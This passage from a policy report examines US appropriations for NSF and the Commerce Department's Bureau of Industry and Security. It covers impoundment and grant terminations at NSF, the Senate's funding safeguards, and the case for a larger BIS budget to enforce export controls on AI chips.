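The final FY2026 agreement largely followed the Senate's position. NSF's total fell 3.4 percent from FY2025, while the research account stayed level at $7.177 billion. COSSA reports a 14 percent cut to that account, but its FY2025 figure includes education. The cuts fell on education, which lost about $234 million, and on the account for NSF's own staff and operations. For staff and operations, the agreement used the administration's figure of $355 million, down 21 percent, instead of the Senate's $444 million.

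NSF reportedly lost a third of its staff between January and July 2025, and the remaining employees must review proposals, choose winners and supervise grants. The Senate Appropriations Committee expected the FY2026 funding to support nearly 10,000 new competitive awards. With fewer program officers, NSF will find it harder to make that many awards well, even if nobody tries to withhold the money.

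For FY2027, the administration requested $3.96 billion for NSF, with AI and quantum science among its priorities. The House committee proposed $7.0 billion, which would cut combined funding for research and education by about 21 percent from FY2026. The committee's report encourages NSF to support research on AI's effects on society and again directs the agency to prioritize AI.

The administration would also close the directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences, which the Senate had asked for guidelines on using AI. The American Educational Research Association's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026) notes that neither the House bill nor its report mentions the closure. The Senate text rejects the closure and would provide about $8.83 billion for NSF, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the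 Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. If the final law is again close to the Senate's figure, NSF's budget will be roughly flat before inflation.

### When appropriated money does not reach researchers

In March 2025 the President declined to designate $234 million for NSF construction as emergency spending, which made the money unavailable. This was the agency's entire construction appropriation for FY2025 and more than two-fifths of the CJS emergency money that the White House did not designate that month. The account pays for large research facilities, including a supercomputing center in Texas.

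The following month NSF began terminating grants it considered inconsistent with its new priorities, including work on diversity and on misinformation. It ended more than 1,600 within a few months. Terminations end projects partway through, and researchers may reasonably avoid topics they think could put a later grant at risk. Terminations do not by themselves reduce NSF's appropriation, because the agency can award the unspent money to others while it remains available. In its FY2026 report the Senate committee wrote that it was "dismayed" by the cancellation of many research programs for undergraduates.

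NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, resigned in April 2025 with more than a year left in his term. He had defended NSF's budget before the subcommittee, including at an April 2023 hearing with the head of NASA. In spring 2026 the administration removed the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies and approves its largest projects. The House bill still kept a budget for the board, according to *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science associations. Widder thinks the board had less protection because Congress ended Senate confirmation for its members in 2012.

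The largest known gap between NSF's appropriation and its spending came in FY2026. NSF withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). The withheld amount is almost 50 times the NAIRR pilot's appropriation. NSF's research money normally stays available for two years, so the agency might still award some of it in FY2027, unless it has committed it elsewhere.

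Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, the President may ask Congress to cancel an appropriation (a rescission) and may withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree, the agency must release the money. The President may also delay spending for a few reasons, such as preparing for contingencies, but not because he disagrees with a program.

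In September 2026 the administration canceled nearly $1 billion in funding through a pocket rescission, timed so that the 45-day congressional review period ran past the end of the fiscal year. Most of the money came from health department programs for refugees and unaccompanied minors (PBS News, *Trump administration uses rare authority to claw back nearly $1B in spending*, 2026). Senators of both parties called the move illegal (Miller, *Trump rescinds nearly $1B in funds approved by Congress*, 2026). The cancellation did not target NSF, but the administration could use the same method on any science funding that is close to expiring.

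Russell Vought, the White House budget director, has argued that the 1974 act is unconstitutional and that an appropriation sets a maximum, not an amount the President must spend. Government lawyers defend grant terminations by citing a regulation that lets agencies end awards that no longer serve their priorities. They also argue that claims for grant money belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award damages but generally cannot order an agency to restore a program. In disputes over withheld money, they argue that the 1974 act leaves enforcement to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, and that grant recipients cannot sue under it.

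Courts have not settled these questions, but the administration has won important early orders from the Supreme Court. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ordered NSF to restore grants to University of California researchers. In August, the Supreme Court provisionally sided with the government in a similar dispute over health research grants, sending claims about terminated grants to the Court of Federal Claims. In September, it let the administration withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid and indicated that the government was probably right about who may sue. Neither Supreme Court order decided whether the 1974 act is constitutional.

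### The safeguards senators wrote

In the final FY2026 agreement, Congress directed NSF to distribute money fairly across its research directorates and not to cut any of them more than 5 percent below its FY2024 level. For computer science, that implies a minimum of about $940 million, nearly three times the administration's request. COSSA called this "an important development" and credited advocacy by scientists.

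The Stand Up for Science Foundation reports that the Senate criticizes the administration in its FY2027 text for not complying with the limit. The limit was only in the explanatory statement, so NSF probably did not risk losing a court case over it.

For FY2027 the Senate committee would require NSF to publish funding opportunities on time. An agency that opens a competition late may not have time to choose grantees before the fiscal year ends, which makes delay a less visible way to avoid spending. The committee also expressed alarm at the dismissal of the National Science Board and would keep the board's budget at about $5 million.

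Another provision would have NSF keep using the indirect cost rates that universities had negotiated as of FY2024. Indirect costs are shared expenses, such as laboratory buildings and computing systems, that universities recover as a percentage of their grants. A lower rate would leave a university with less money for the same research. The provision would make it harder for the White House budget office to impose lower rates through its proposed grant rule, but it would not block the rule itself.

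The foundation describes most of these protections as report language, the same form as the directorate limit that NSF disregarded. Writing a spending minimum for each directorate into the act would bind NSF more firmly, but it would also make it harder for the agency to move money toward a promising field mid-year. Appropriators have traditionally wanted NSF to have that freedom.

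## Funding for export-control enforcement and other Commerce work on AI

In its last two budgets, the administration proposed deep cuts to NIST and NSF but record increases for BIS. Senators of both parties also want to give the bureau more money. They disagree with the administration mainly over which chips it lets companies sell to China.

### What BIS does about AI chips

A company that wants to export an advanced AI chip to China or another restricted destination needs a license from BIS. Engineers and analysts in the bureau's Export Administration unit review the application, usually together with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. The same unit writes the rules on which chips need a license.

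The Export Enforcement unit looks for goods that were exported illegally or ended up with the wrong user. Its officers carry out end-use checks, visiting foreign buyers to see whether they received the goods and are using them as declared. Its special agents investigate suspected violations. BIS can then fine a company or bar it from exporting, and the Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases.

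The BIS appropriation pays for licensing, end-use checks and investigations. Other accounts pay the prosecutors, the customs inspectors, and the FBI and Homeland Security agents who work on some of the same cases.

BIS spends only part of its budget on AI chips, and its FY2026 budget submission does not list that spending separately. The bureau also investigates whether imports such as steel and lumber threaten national security, which is the legal basis for many of the administration's tariffs, and it enforces a ban on Chinese and Russian software in new cars. In a written statement to the subcommittee in April 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick credited the bureau with helping to negotiate lower drug prices.

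### Officers, cases and inspections

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) lists $86.0 million for enforcement in FY2024, $74.2 million for Export Administration, and $30.9 million for management and the office that handles the car rules. The bureau had about 150 criminal investigators in the United States and 12 export control officers abroad, in ten cities including Beijing, Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai. In the most recent fiscal year it completed just over 1,440 end-use checks in 60 countries, an average of 24 per country, covering every kind of controlled product.

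Each Bureau of Industry and Security field agent handled 23 cases on average, according to one page of the submission, or 26 cases and 19 further leads, according to another. FBI and Homeland Security agents who do similar work typically handle 6 to 10. Even the bureau's lower figure is more than twice the top of that range, though agencies may count cases differently and the bureau has a clear incentive to stress the comparison when asking for money. Bureau officials wrote that the workload keeps agents from pursuing many potential violations.

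To bring a case, agents also need a technical specialist to determine whether the item required a license, and BIS had only 33. For FY2026, it requested 193 more agents and 19 more specialists. This would have raised the number of agents per specialist from about 4.5 to 6.6, although BIS described the ratio as similar. Some of the new agents might therefore have spent their time waiting for technical reviews.

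Licensing also has a staffing problem. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* notes that Export Administration has 218 employees and reviews more than 30,000 license applications a year. That is about 140 applications per employee, though many of them work on tariffs or foreign investment rather than licensing.

The bureau has grown somewhat since then. The head of BIS testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the enforcement unit has 299 positions, up from 247 in FY2024, with 25 officials stationed overseas (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Some of these authorized positions may be vacant.

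### From $191 million to a possible $414 million

Congress gave BIS $191 million in each of FY2023, FY2024 and FY2025, while the government repeatedly expanded its controls on AI chips. Of the FY2025 funding, $20 million was emergency money that depended on the President's designation. At the subcommittee's June 2025 hearing, Patty Murray said the President had blocked emergency funding that the department counted on for export controls, among other things, according to the transcript in Rev's *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*. If that included the whole $20 million, BIS had $171 million to spend that year.

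| Millions of dollars | Request | House committee bill | Senate text | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2026 | 303 | 303 | 211 | 235 |
| FY2027 | 450 | 450 | 414.2 | – |

For FY2026, the House committee proposed the full 59 percent increase requested for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). The Senate committee proposed less than a fifth of the requested increase. The final $235 million was $44 million (23 percent) more than in FY2025, and much closer to the Senate's figure than to the House's.

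The Senate has since moved most of the way toward the administration's position. Its draft FY2027 text would give BIS $414.2 million, 76 percent more than in FY2026 and more than twice the FY2025 amount. The House committee would provide the full $450 million, a 91.5 percent increase, while cutting the Commerce Department as a whole by almost $1 billion. The Senate has a larger total to divide, so it can increase funding for BIS without such deep cuts elsewhere.

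Most of the requested increase is for enforcement. Kessler told the House committee that the enforcement unit's budget would rise from $122 million to $301 million, its positions from 299 to 669, and its overseas staff from 25 to 65. Export Administration would get $11.7 million for 38 more engineers and other technical experts, and the tariff investigations would get another $20 million. According to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026), 290 of the new agents and 23 support specialists would cost nearly $152 million, or about $485,000 per position. At that rate, the $35.8 million difference between the House and Senate bills would pay for about 74 positions.

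The deadline for committing the money could matter as much as the amount. Under the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft (2026), BIS could keep $94 million until it is spent but would have to commit the other $320 million by September 30, 2027. If Congress finished the bill in March, BIS would have six months to commit that money, and recruiting, vetting and training a federal agent can easily take longer. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) is more practical here because it puts no time limit on $180 million. Neither bill sets an amount for AI chips or divides the account between licensing and enforcement.

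BIS received $235 million in FY2026, 23.5 times the $10 million ceiling on the AI center's funding. The BIS budget had grown 23 percent since FY2024, while the center's ceiling had not changed. Their costs differ, however, because BIS is a worldwide enforcement agency and the center is a small testing unit.

### What appropriators wrote about chips

The Senate Appropriations Committee's FY2026 report included eleven paragraphs of instructions to BIS. Only two were about AI chips, and the others covered subjects from Russian oil tankers to gene-edited crops.

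The committee described a "growing national security threat" from illegal exports of advanced semiconductors and AI chips. It encouraged BIS to set up a program to reward and protect whistleblowers, and directed the Commerce Department to submit a plan within 120 days of the bill becoming law. The plan was to cover eligibility, secure reporting channels, protection of informants' identities, and the likely cost. BIS would pay a reward only after a tip led to a successful enforcement action. Rewards make sense for smuggling because employees of a shipping company or server reseller may know about a diversion long before an inspector does. The annual appropriations act already lets BIS pay informers, but the committee's report provided no separate money for a program.

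The other paragraph was about the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration regulation that would have limited chip exports to most countries. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. The committee urged the department to "balance commercial interest with national security" in whatever replaced the rule, and added that American leadership depends on foreign adoption of American technology. This guidance leaves the administration free to set almost any chip policy.

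### What Lutnick told the subcommittee

In June 2025, Lutnick told the subcommittee that BIS and the Justice Department had secured 22 convictions, 32 arrests and 38 indictments and seized more than $225 million in goods. These figures covered all exports.

Chips came up more often at the next budget hearing, on April 22, 2026. Moran asked how BIS was using the $44 million increase, according to Rev's transcript, *Commerce Department Budget Hearing*. Lutnick replied that BIS was hiring more law enforcement officers and that it brought in much more than it spent, with $308 million in fines in 2025. Moran offered to help and asked to hear about further needs.

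Lutnick told the House subcommittee the next day that new agents would pay for themselves. Recent totals support this, but they depend on a few very large cases. Kessler put penalties at $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, somewhat more than Lutnick's figure. Applied Materials settled a case over chipmaking equipment for $252 million, and Cadence received a $95 million penalty over chip design software. Large American companies can pay such fines, but a shell company that smuggles AI servers may have no assets by the time an agent finds it. Fines generally go to the Treasury, so they do not increase the subcommittee's allocation.

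Democrats on the subcommittee focused on chip policy. Van Hollen supported doubling the BIS budget but asked Lutnick to commit to reinstating the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions on listed companies to firms they own at least half of. In November 2025, the administration had suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. Lutnick called it a smart thing to consider but said other officials were leading the China negotiations. Van Hollen complained that each official sent him to another, though everyone he spoke to favored the rule.

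Shaheen and Chris Coons of Delaware asked about Nvidia's H200, an AI chip one generation older than its Blackwell line. The administration had approved its export to China in January. Coons said the H200 was six times as powerful as the chip previously approved for China, and that China's military could access anything a Chinese company bought. Lutnick answered that the United States was not selling China its best chips. He also said no H200s had been sold there so far, because the Chinese government wanted its companies to invest in domestic chips.

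### Would more money reduce smuggling?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the advocacy group that also lobbied for NIST's AI funding, urged appropriators to provide the full FY2027 request. In its letter, the group cites Justice Department cases involving billions of dollars' worth of AI chips smuggled into China, often through shell companies in countries with little enforcement capacity. It argues that BIS needs more officers on the ground and better technology. The staffing figures make the need for more officers plausible. With 12 officers abroad, smugglers had little reason to expect a visit, and an agent with more than 20 cases may not reach a shell company before it closes. Better technology is less certain, since Kessler gave no amount for it in his testimony.

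Skeptics can point to three other limits. First, as Van Hollen's questions suggest, new agents have no violation to investigate if a restricted company may legally buy through a subsidiary or the government licenses the sale. Second, BIS cannot hire and train hundreds of people at once. Third, it needs more than agents. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* criticizes the bureau's FY2027 request, which would bring it to 1,077 positions, for neglecting licensing, guidance and outreach to exporters. The 38 technical positions would help a little, although Kessler described their work mainly as support for enforcement.

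Foreign cooperation is harder to secure with funding. American officers have no police powers abroad, so an end-use check generally requires the host government's consent. BIS says it has built partnerships with transshipment hubs such as Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and more officers could strengthen those partnerships. But a government that profits from the trade can still refuse a check or delay it until the goods are gone.

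The case for more money is strong if the goal is to catch smugglers, because BIS started with so few people, but much weaker if the goal is to limit China's total computing power, which also depends on licensed sales and Chinese production. The bureau's usual measures of success will not show whether more money is justified, because fines, arrests and completed checks do not reveal how many chips got through.

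### Promoting AI exports and studying accountability

The Commerce Department also promotes AI exports. In July 2025 the President ordered it to create the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies offer foreign buyers packages of chips, models and applications. The International Trade Administration (ITA), which helps American businesses sell abroad, runs the program.

Appropriators have not set aside a specific amount for the program. The House Appropriations Committee lists the order among those its FY2027 bill supports, but neither chamber's bill mentions AI in its paragraph on ITA. The administration has also sought to cut ITA's budget, requesting $440 million for each of FY2026 and FY2027, and the House committee agreed both times. The Senate committee proposed $605 million for FY2026, and the final law provided $582 million, according to the Senate Appropriations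 Committee. The Senate's FY2027 text would provide $590 million. These totals include some fees, which is why the House committee's summary lists $420 million for FY2027. Under the House bill, ITA would have to run a new export program with about a quarter less money than in FY2026.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advises the President on communications policy. In March 2024 it published recommendations on AI accountability, including independent audits of high-risk systems and more disclosure by developers. NTIA received about $51 million in FY2026. For FY2027, the House bill would provide $47 million, with no separate amount for AI. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans list $51 million and mention only broadband.

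NTIA's broadband grants have since become a tool of AI policy. In December 2025 the President ordered the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and to deny certain leftover broadband money to states that have them. About $21 billion remains, and it comes from the 2021 infrastructure law, not the yearly CJS bill. At the April 2026 hearing, Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked how a state legislator could tell which laws were too onerous. Lutnick suggested working out best practices together but offered no test.
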